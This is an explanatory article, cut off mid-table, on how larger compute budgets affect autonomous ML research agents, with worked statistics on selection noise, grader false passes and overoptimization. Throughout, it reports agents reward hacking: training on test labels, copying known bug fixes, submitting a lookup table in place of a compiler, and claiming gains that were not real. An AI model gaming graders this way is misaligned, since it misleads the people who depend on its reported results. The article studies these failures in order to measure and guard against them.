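# Does a larger compute budget help autonomous research agents, or only make their exploits more effective?

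## What a research agent spends, and three ways its score can rise

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets a series of experiments with little or no human help. Many of these agents work on machine learning. They edit the code that trains a model, run the training, check a score and keep the edits that raised it. A language model plans the experiments and writes the code. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools and memory and enforces the rules of the run.

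A run's budget is everything it may consume. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten agents 1,000 hours on GPUs (the processors that train neural networks), $300 for model calls and up to six days to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. A larger budget usually raises the final score, but that doesn't always mean the agent has built something better, because a score can also rise through luck or a flaw in the scoring.

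### One run from start to finish

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is one of the simplest working setups for autonomous research. It gives an agent a single GPU and the training code of a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the model now predicts unseen text better, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. The agent may change anything in the training file, but it may not edit the file that contains the evaluation.

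In an invented example, a company has an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes with 80% accuracy. It gives an agent the training code, one GPU for four days and $100 of credit for model calls, and asks it to raise the accuracy. The agent reads the code, proposes a change such as a different learning-rate schedule, edits the training script and trains the classifier, which takes half an hour. A test program then runs the new classifier on 200 labeled photographs and returns the share it got right. The agent keeps the change if the share went up and otherwise restores the old code. It repeats this process until it runs out of GPU time or credit, or decides to stop, and then submits its best version. The run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions, outputs and results.

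More elaborate agents have the same core. Meta's system in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of candidate programs instead of one current best, and makes new ones by altering one existing program or combining two.

### Five things that go by the name of compute

In the invented run, one GPU can complete 192 half-hour trainings in four days. Suppose the work between two trainings costs $1 in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for when a model reads or writes. The $100 would then run out after 100 experiments, and the GPU would sit idle for most of the last two days. Adding a second GPU would not allow any more experiments.

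In RSI Arena, Grok 4.7 used up its credit at hour 102 of 144, after 4,255 model calls, with 698 GPU-hours left. Muse Spark 1.3 worked until the deadline and used all its GPU-hours but less than half its credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose to stop at hour 12, with credit and 981 GPU-hours left, after its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had set for itself.

GPU time limits the number and size of experiments. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that on compute-heavy tasks, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish on one GPU tests roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day. GPU time can also make up most of the cost of a run. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its harness was wasteful (METR, 2026).

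Tokens limit how much the agent can read, plan and check. More money buys more tokens, but a model can hold only so much text in view at once, and a long run fills that space with its own history. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, to beat the baselines in recent papers. Its gains typically flattened after about nine hours, which they connect with the agent losing track of its accumulated context. When they resumed the best run on each task with 12 more hours and $10 more credit, outcomes did not improve.

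An agent uses up time even when none of its experiments is running. The RSI Arena agents shared 64 GPUs, and one of Kimi K3's jobs waited in the queue for 30 hours and 43 minutes. Four agents filled their storage quotas, which caused jobs to fail. GLM-5.3 could not submit the output of a training job that had hit the 24-hour limit.

Parallel attempts save time if the agent can make use of them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran independent attempts on eight GPUs, each attempt starting from scratch. Scores rose quickly, then leveled off at the score that a single GPU with an evolving population eventually reached. Scores went higher when the eight GPUs shared one population. Parallel jobs hurt the ResearchGym agent. In one run it launched three training jobs, mistook their empty logs for failures, and canceled all three after 52 minutes.

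Queries to the scoring program may take almost no compute, so they are easy to overlook when counting what an agent uses. But every answer gives the agent some information about the test. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) limited agents to 50 queries, each of which returned only a yes or no on whether the new model beat the best so far. These agents did as well as others that received full numerical scores, so a good search may need much less feedback from the scoring program than agents usually get.

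A run can also stall even when the agent has all five. One prolific human contributor to the speed contest that METR used said ideas had been the bottleneck, not compute.

### The grader, the visible score and the hidden score

The grader is the test or program that turns the agent's result into a score. In the example, it is the script that runs the classifier on the 200 photographs. Its output is a visible score, which the agent can see during the run and use to choose between candidates. The company also keeps 10,000 other photographs on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Accuracy on those is a hidden score, which the agent never sees and cannot influence.

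The company wants a classifier that works on next month's photographs. The hidden score is a better indicator of that because it wasn't used to pick the winner. Hambardzumyan and colleagues separate the data further. They use 80% of the labeled data for training, 10% to score candidates during the search and 10% to choose the final one, and they report results on another set. The agents see labels only for the training portion.

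### Three ways to gain five points

Suppose the run ends with a visible score of 85%. The classifier now gets 170 of the 200 photographs right instead of 160, a gain of only ten photographs.

The agent may have found a better method. For example, it might have trained the network on cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures, so that the network learned to recognize a dog facing either way. The network then makes a quarter fewer mistakes, both on these photographs and on others, so the hidden score also rises to about 85%.

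The agent may have been lucky. Training starts from random numbers, and the seed that generates them affects which photographs the finished classifier gets wrong. If each photograph were an independent draw with an 80% chance of success, a classifier no better than the old one would still score 85% or more about once in twenty tries. Retrained copies of one classifier tend to agree on many photographs, so the real chance is smaller, but the agent has a hundred tries and keeps the highest score. The result is selection noise, the apparent gain from picking the luckiest of many noisy measurements, and the hidden score stays near 80%.

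Larger tests shrink this effect. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that runs differing only in their seed averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image set with 10,000 test pictures, and that the best run exceeded 95%. Hunting for good seeds is familiar enough that Picard (2021) scanned up to 10,000 of them in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. A five-point gain from seed luck is plausible on 200 photographs but would be astonishing on CIFAR-10.

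Or the agent may have trained on the test. The 200 test photographs and their labels are on the same disk, and the agent adds fifty of them to the training data. The old classifier got forty of those right and the new one has memorized all fifty. The ten extra correct answers raise the visible score to 85%, but the hidden score does not change. This is an exploit, a method that raises the score by using a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. The usual name for the behavior is reward hacking.

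| What the agent did | Visible score | Visible score, retrained with new seeds | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a better method | 85% | about 85% | about 85% |
| Kept a lucky seed | 85% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Trained on 50 test photographs | 85% | about 85% | about 80% |

Retraining exposes the lucky seed but not the leaked labels, since the classifier memorizes the same fifty answers under any seed.

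Researchers have seen all three kinds of score increase in real agents. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but fresh measurements of their final code showed no gain over the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements that partly held up. To invite cheating, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. Agents then trained on the test, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. When agents had a neutral prompt and could see only scores, validation and hidden results stayed close on all eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet.

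Agents sometimes exploit a score under less pressure than this. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in small data-modeling tasks and asked seven agents to optimize a public score. In half the runs, they also warned the agents against such shortcuts. AI judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. In one task, every label is a coin flip, so an honest method can beat 50% only by chance, and a steady gain must be false.

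Some gains fall between these categories. If the company instead wanted 85% accuracy in the shortest possible training time, the agent could make the script check the score every few steps and halt at the first reading of 85%, even if the next reading would have been 84%. The agent would have touched no labels and the classifier would have reached the target, but the time saved would depend on that exact target and might vanish at 86%. METR's agents did much the same, stopping at the first check that reached the required loss, or freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. METR treats this as a special case of reward hacking. The contest's maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but would still reject these versions as brittle.

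Luck can also become exploitation when an agent deliberately reruns an experiment until the result passes a test. In earlier runs of the experiments behind Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, models abused the number of samples to get past a statistical test. Prime Intellect now accepts a record only after eight training runs on fixed seeds that the agent cannot change.

### Two views of a larger budget

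*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that small fixed budgets hide what agents can do. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software-engineering tasks, and that agents solved around 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the run ended too early. AISI adds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, and that on a health benchmark every model leveled off within its usual budget. The classifier agent can measure the effect of every change, so it should benefit from more compute.

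The opposing worry is that an agent searching harder against a flawed measure will find the flaws. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs that people have since fixed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the project history was sealed and the internet restricted, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Attempts to cheat were also more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The agent can't be relied on to notice that its score is wrong, either. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a scientific-modeling run in which the top-scoring candidate was the one that broke the model, and argues that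 whoever is optimizing a score is worst placed to see such errors.

More search does not always lead to more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own harness and were selected only by a numerical grade. On a separate set of GPU-programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for a late descendant. Searching over agent designs is different from giving one agent a longer run, but the result counts against any simple rule that optimization pressure produces exploits.

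Both views can be right about the same run. The classifier agent might discover cropping and mirroring on the first day, for a legitimate gain of three points, and find the labels on the disk on the third day, for two more. A one-day budget would have hidden part of the agent's ability only if it had more legitimate ideas to come, and the four-day budget also gave the agent time to find the exploit. Jain's figures for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, allow a rough split between legitimate gains and exploits. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, Opus 4.8's score rose from 79.5% to 91.2% in the ordinary harness and from 74.4% to 82.0% in the sealed one. So about eight of the twelve points remained in the sealed harness. These are coding tasks, and the gap between the two harnesses does not widen evenly from one setting to the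 next.

How much a larger budget improves real performance therefore depends partly on the grader. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on data-science competitions with and without the fixed, hidden evaluation. When agents scored themselves on splits they chose, their average percentile rank on the real test was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the hidden evaluation, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. The researchers attributed the stagnation mainly to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code, which steered the search toward candidates that were no better.

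## Why a longer search raises real gains, lucky scores and exploits together

A longer search gives a research agent more candidates to choose from, and so more chances of a better method, a lucky measurement or an exploit. It is easiest to calculate how fast each of these chances grows if attempts are independent, although real agents learn from earlier attempts.

### The luckiest of 650 timings

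Suppose an agent is trying to shorten a training run. It writes 650 variants of the program and times each one once. None is faster than the original, but the timings are normally distributed around a common mean, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. How much faster will the best variant look?

Write Φ(x) for the chance that one timing beats the mean by less than x standard deviations. The chance that all n timings do so is Φ(x)^n. For n = 650 this equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.9989, which puts x at about 3.07. So in half of all such searches the winner looks more than 3.07 standard deviations better than the mean. The average winner looks slightly better still, because a few searches turn up extreme values. The exact average is

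E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. For n = 650 it comes to about 3.1 standard deviations, or 0.93 seconds, with no real gain at all. If the agent times every variant eight times and averages the results, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √8 to 0.106 seconds, and the false gain shrinks to about 0.33 seconds.

The expected false gain reaches 0.46 seconds, about half of the 0.93 seconds, within the first ten variants. By 650 variants, doubling the search again adds only about 0.06 seconds. A plot of the best score so far therefore climbs steeply and then flattens. A search that finds real improvements with diminishing returns produces the same pattern, so you can't tell false gains from real ones by the shape of the curve.

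If the variants really differ, with true speeds that have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the standard deviation of the measured times is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316 seconds, and the best of 650 looks 0.98 seconds faster. On average, the real share of that gain equals the real share of the variance, here 0.01 out of 0.10, so the true gain is about 0.10 seconds. More attempts raise the real and the lucky part in the same proportion. Timing each variant eight times increases the real share, so that the winner looks 0.45 seconds faster and really is 0.21 seconds faster. Even if the budget covers only 650 timings in total, testing 81 variants eight times each gives a real gain of about 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.10 seconds for 650 variants timed once.

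*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with GEPA, a program that improves a language model's prompts by trial and selection. When GEPA chose between prompts on 16 validation examples, the winner's validation score implied a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, the implied gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real ones 0.8 and 1.9. An accuracy of around 65% has a standard deviation of about 12 points when measured on 16 examples and about 3 points on 256. The larger validation set brought the implied gains much closer to the real ones, but it did not make the prompts significantly better or worse.

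*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two errors that are both called the "winner's curse": the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its own true value, and the gap between that estimate and the value of the truly best option. Luck always inflates the reported gain, but an overrated winner may still be the best candidate available. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), agents that reused one benchmark and always kept the top scorer accepted some false improvements. Yet their real improvement averaged 7.04 points over 30 runs, against 7.02 for a method designed to avoid false acceptances. A strict correction for multiple comparisons, which demands stronger evidence the more candidates there are, brought only 2.35 points because it also rejected most of the real improvements.

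### Rare exploits become likely ones

Let p be the chance that a single attempt contains an exploit. A run of n independent attempts then contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 0.5% for illustration, but measured rates vary widely with the model and the task. The last column adds a filter that catches 90% of exploits, which lowers p to 0.05%.

| Attempts | False gain from luck, one timing each | False gain from luck, eight timings each | Chance of at least one exploit | Same, with the filter |
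|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 s | 0.16 s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.75 s | 0.27 s | 39% | 5% |
| 650 | 0.93 s | 0.33 s | 96% | 28% |

Two pilot runs of ten attempts each would probably show no exploit. A filter that catches nine exploits in ten helps a great deal at 650 attempts, but at 6,500 the chance that at least one exploit gets through is back to 96%. In this model, the filter allows a search ten times as long at the same risk.

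The agent keeps whatever scores highest, and an exploit can raise the score far more than an honest improvement can. If skipping part of the work saves five seconds, that variant beats every honest one, even those with lucky scores. The chance of submitting an exploit is therefore nearly the same as the chance of finding one.

A smaller exploit can lose to a variant that was timed on a lucky run. Suppose exactly one of the 650 variants contains an exploit, which saves half a second, and the others are no faster than the original. With one timing each, the luckiest of the others will usually look about 0.93 seconds faster than the original, and the exploit ranks first only about one time in ten. With eight timings each, the luckiest looks only 0.33 seconds faster, and the exploit ranks first more than nine times in ten. Careful measurement removes lucky winners but makes exploits easier to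 select, because their effect is repeatable.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that discarded real work in this way. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine those features. On one task, a coding agent had to write a C compiler, while a search program called AIDE kept a tree of the agent's attempts and chose which ones to develop. One early attempt was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another attempt ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. AIDE selected the lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

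A filter also changes which exploits remain, because only those it fails to detect get through. Picking the top score then favors the ones that raise the score most. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes this for language models that first screen their answers for safety and then return the highest-scoring one. The second step can favor unsafe answers that passed the screen. So the filter's catch rate on a random sample of exploits may overstate its protection against the exploit the search would select.

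### Graders that pass wrong answers

Many graders return only a pass or a fail, and wrong work can pass without any exploit. Let p now stand for the chance that an attempt is right, t for the chance that the grader accepts a right answer (the true-positive rate) and f for the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). One attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability pt and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

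pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts, n, does not appear in this formula. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, each attempt has the same odds as the last, and a rejection does not change the probability that the next pass will be genuine.

If a grader accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and 10% of an agent's attempts are right, then 85% of accepted answers are right. If only 1% of attempts are right, the share falls to 34%, because the 99 wrong attempts in every hundred produce about two false passes for each genuine one. On this harder task, with up to ten attempts, an agent that submits its first accepted answer will submit a right one 9% of the time and a wrong one 17% of the time. Allowing up to a hundred attempts raises those figures to 32% and 63%, more than tripling both. For 85% of accepted answers to be right on this task, the grader's false-positive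 rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no amount of resampling can push accuracy past the ceiling set by the grader's false passes. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used its ordinary tests as the grader. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which accepted solutions were right. Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests. For some of these models, accuracy among accepted solutions was lower than what GPT-4o, a strong model of the time, achieved with one attempt, so even an infinite budget could not close the gap.

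In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts because the tasks varied in difficulty. A language model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so a longer search is probably working on a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues also built a mathematical model with two kinds of task and fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In the fitted version, 58% of tasks are easy, Llama writes a correct solution 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong solutions pass the tests. A solution accepted on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time, one accepted on the second attempt 58%, and one accepted on the fifth less than 40%.

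The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does. When Stroebl and colleagues set that harm at four times the value of a right answer, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. These models are old and the tasks are small, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any grader with f above zero. It does not apply to a formal proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs.

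Running the same test twice won't lower f if the test makes the same mistake both times, so a second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows for correlation between repeated calls to one grader when it works out how to divide a budget between producing answers and checking them.

False passes in agents' work are often innocent in this way. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Showing agents some tests of combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but more tests widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

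### When more search makes the result worse

Luck and a fixed false-positive rate make extra search less valuable than it looks, but they don't make the chosen result worse. More search makes the result worse only if the grader's errors grow at the top of the scale. Researchers have studied this most closely in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, picks one.

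Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline with a substitute for human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth, and smaller reward models trained on its verdicts did the picking. The true reward R, counted from what the model achieves without any selection, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's normal output. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets the strength of the later decline, and both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

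The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows so slowly with n, going past the peak loses little of the gain at first. If the peak were at 100 samples, 10 samples would give 86% of the maximum gain, 650 would give 95%, and 60,000 would give 56%. With larger reward models, β was smaller, so the gain declined less.

Gao and colleagues attribute α to ordinary noise, which makes the true gain smaller than the visible one, as with the 650 timings, but still lets it rise. They attribute β, the source of the decline, mainly to answers so unlike the reward model's training data that its scores no longer track quality. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and that the law may break down for models that can. Today's research agents can, so the 2022 curve is better read as a description of earlier models than as a forecast for current agents.

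A newer scaling law, from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), ties the useful amount of search to the quality of the grader. The best achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence is larger, more search doesn't help unless the grader also gets more data.

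Whether a decline occurs depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all candidates have a true quality of 1 and half have 0, and the visible score adds an independent error. A good candidate needs an error of 4 to score 5, while a bad one needs an error of 5. The chance that a candidate scoring 5 is good therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table shows the chance that a candidate with a given score is good under three standard error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

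| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tail) | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 75% | 68% | 55% |

If errors are normally distributed, each step up in score is harder to explain by error alone, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is almost as common as one of 19, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for quality with no upper bound. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but falls back to the average of unselected candidates if errors are heavy-tailed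 enough. They tested two reward models and found that both looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

Timing noise is usually light-tailed, while an exploit is a rare and very large error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a defect in a grader can go unnoticed. With 64 samples, almost half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, a region that barely affects the grader's average accuracy. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores is practically undetectable until the number of attempts reaches about 1/δ, or around 200 if it affects the top 0.5%. A curve that rises all the way to 100 attempts therefore can't be used to predict what happens at 1,000.

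They also found that normally distributed errors can be harmful if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad candidates with huge errors, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. This could plausibly happen to research agents, since a broken program's measurements may vary much more than a working one's.

Real reward models have done less harm than the theory allows. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, making 65 combinations, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers had below-average accuracy in only six combinations, all on a programming task. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as they chose between two answers, and the worst had reduced it by 17 points by 32.

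Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as the number of samples n grows, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. They call the turning point from gain to loss the hacking threshold. The later theorem by Gui and colleagues allows several turns, but no more than there are in the relationship between score and true quality. In a test with 60,000 answers, Khalaf and colleagues made the grader wrong only about the top 5%. From about 50 samples on, a rule that sometimes passed over the top-scoring answer earned roughly 10% more true reward than one that always took it.

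### Agents that learn during a run

A research agent reads its results and builds on them, so its attempts are not independent. The noise calculation still roughly holds, because each new measurement has its own random error. But a lucky score does extra damage when later attempts have to beat it. In the timing example, the record after 650 variants is 0.93 seconds better than the true value. A new variant that really saves half a second would beat that record on a single timing less than one time in ten, so the agent would usually discard it.

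Agents also build on improvements that aren't real. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning one configuration of a speedrun task changed the model's prediction error by more than most of the agents' edits did. Agents reported improvements several times more often than real improvements occurred, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. On a chip-design task, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to beat the run's best than ones they said nothing about. A longer run can therefore use much of its budget following up an early lucky score.

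Attempts also repeat each other. *Organon* (2026), a study of evolutionary search, describes a run in which four of eight attempts independently made the same change, and all four lost. If every idea in a run of 650 attempts appeared four times, the agent would explore only about 160 ideas. With a 0.5% chance of an exploit per idea, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 96% to about 56%. The chance of a real discovery would fall too, but the chance of a lucky score would not, because each copy is measured separately. In the same study, a candidate recorded at 3.29 scored 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15 when the official evaluator ran again on the unchanged file.

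Changes also succeed less often later in a search. *Rehearse* (2026) examined logs of agents improving published methods and found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations but only 43% from the sixth onward. Among the changes that helped, the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Measurement noise doesn't shrink along with the gains, so more of the apparent progress late in a run is likely to be luck. Results also depend on the agent's judgment. With the same 100 experiments, the paper's modified agent improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the standard agent.

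The exploit formula is the least reliable of these calculations because p can rise or fall. An agent may turn to the grader's weaknesses when it runs out of honest ideas, and once it keeps an exploit, every later version inherits it. Selection can also lower p, as it did along the line of agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, though that experiment did not establish which changes were responsible. p may also differ between runs. Suppose half of all runs never exploit and the other half do so in 1% of attempts. The average is still 0.5%, and after ten attempts about 5% of runs contain an exploit, as the formula predicts. After 650 attempts, 50% of runs contain one, while the formula predicts 96%. Short pilot runs could not have revealed this difference.

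Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between coding agents' visible and hidden scores at each step of the search. The typical gap never closed, and for two of the three agent systems it clearly widened late in the search. The worst gaps often grew larger. When the search followed a single line of changes and kept the best version so far, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, the typical gap stayed flatter but above zero.

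## Measuring the return on a larger budget

A returns curve plots performance against budget for the same agent and task. The best visible score so far is a poor measure of performance, because luck alone can make it climb and then flatten as real progress does. A trustworthy curve needs hidden scores and enough repeated runs to separate the effect of the budget from ordinary variation between runs.

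### A budget experiment, step by step

Suppose the company with the image classifier wants to know whether an eight-day run would be worth twice the price of a four-day run. It keeps the model, harness, instructions and starting code the same, and chooses budgets of one, two, four and eight GPU-days. Each GPU-day comes with $50 of model credit, enough for the agent to keep the GPU busy. If the credit stayed at $100 while GPU time doubled, the curve would flatten simply because the credit ran out.

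The company starts five new runs at each level and tells the agent its limit at the outset. The agent chooses its final version by the visible score, and the company tests that version once on the 10,000 hidden photographs. A run that crashes or submits nothing counts as 80%, the accuracy of the classifier the company already has. Leaving failures out would flatter whichever budget produced the most of them. The invented results look like this:

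| Budget | Average hidden accuracy, five runs |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU-day | 82.0% |
| 2 GPU-days | 83.1% |
| 4 GPU-days | 83.9% |
| 8 GPU-days | 85.0% |

The budget belongs on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling covers the same distance. On an ordinary axis, the step from four days to eight would fill half the plot and squeeze the earlier steps together. The company then fits the line

accuracy = a + b · log₂(budget).

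The slope b is the gain per doubling, here 0.98 points. Its uncertainty depends on the standard deviation σ between runs with the same budget. With r runs at each of L levels spaced one doubling apart, the standard error is

SE(b) = σ / √(r · L(L² − 1)/12).

If σ is 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.30, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.6 points per doubling of the budget. With only one run per level, the standard error would be 0.67, too large to rule out that the extra budget had no effect.

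The company, though, is asking about the last doubling. The measured gain from four days to eight is 1.1 points, with a standard error of σ√(2/r), or 0.95, so the real gain could easily be zero or two points. Measuring this gain as precisely as the overall slope would take 50 runs at each of the two levels. The slope is more precise only because the fit assumes that every doubling brings the same gain, and that assumption is most doubtful at the largest budgets, which also cost the most.

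The 20 runs use 75 GPU-days, 40 of them at the top budget level. Five more runs at 16 GPU-days each would use another 80, more than the first 20 runs combined. METR spent over $10,000 on preliminary runs of a single task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model.

An experiment with many tasks should use the same tasks at every budget and average the per-task gains, because scores usually vary far more between tasks than between budgets. For example, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested on 30 data-science competitions improved its average percentile rank from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the averages were independent, the 4.2-point gain would have a standard error of 4.9 points and would look like noise. But both averages come from the same runs on the same competitions, so much of the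 error cancels when you subtract one from the other.

A straight line can't go on forever when the score has a ceiling. An S-shaped curve is often a better description:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid the time at which the agent gets halfway there and β the steepness. With a ceiling of 100, t_mid of eight hours and β of 1, the score after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours is 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89. The gain per doubling rises from 9 points to 17 and then falls back to 9. Someone who measured only from 2 to 16 hours would see something close to a straight line, and would predict about 97 points at 64 hours instead of 89. Someone who stopped at two hours would make the opposite mistake and expect too little from the next few doublings.

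### One long run or several limited ones

A single eight-day run, with the agent's work tested after one, two, four and eight days, would take 8 GPU-days per repeat instead of the 15 needed for separate runs. Comparing the run with its own earlier states also removes the variation between runs.

An agent that expects to have eight days may spend the first one cleaning data and trying out very different methods, while an agent with a one-day limit would tune the existing classifier and submit. In that case, taking the one-day score from the long run makes the one-day budget look worse than it is and exaggerates the return on the other seven days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared eight GPUs with one. For the same total GPU time, the eight-GPU version was slightly behind at first, probably because it spent its first few GPU-hours building up a varied population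 of programs. Scores from a single run are also correlated, since a lucky first day carries over into every later reading.

The scoring rule can also change the curve. In AISI's budget experiments, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), agents had very large token limits and could submit up to 999 answers. A run got full credit from its first correct answer onward, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so the curve could never fall. Such a curve shows whether a solution was within the agent's reach, but an agent that hands over one final result may do worse. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and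 then moved away from it.

Separate runs with assigned limits avoid both problems but require more runs. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) gave ten open models limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds on four competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. Each model had five runs per competition and limit, and the final score came from labels the agent could not access. The total was 600 runs, which is practical when the longest lasts 20 minutes.

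Extending a finished run doesn't measure the effect of giving an agent a larger budget from the start. The ResearchGym agent's best runs gained nothing from an extension, which is good evidence against extending those particular runs. But the agent might have used the extra time better if it had known about it when it began.

In any design, the experimenter should record both each run's compute budget and how much of it the run used. On four of McFadyen and colleagues' five main benchmarks, over 90% of the runs without feedback ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting the same answer. A higher limit would have made no difference to those runs or to the RSI Arena agent that stopped at hour 12.

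### Raising the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five main benchmarks: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench. Each model had ten runs per task, and in only five of them did it learn after each submission whether it was right. The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest one tested. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget over that range.

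| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
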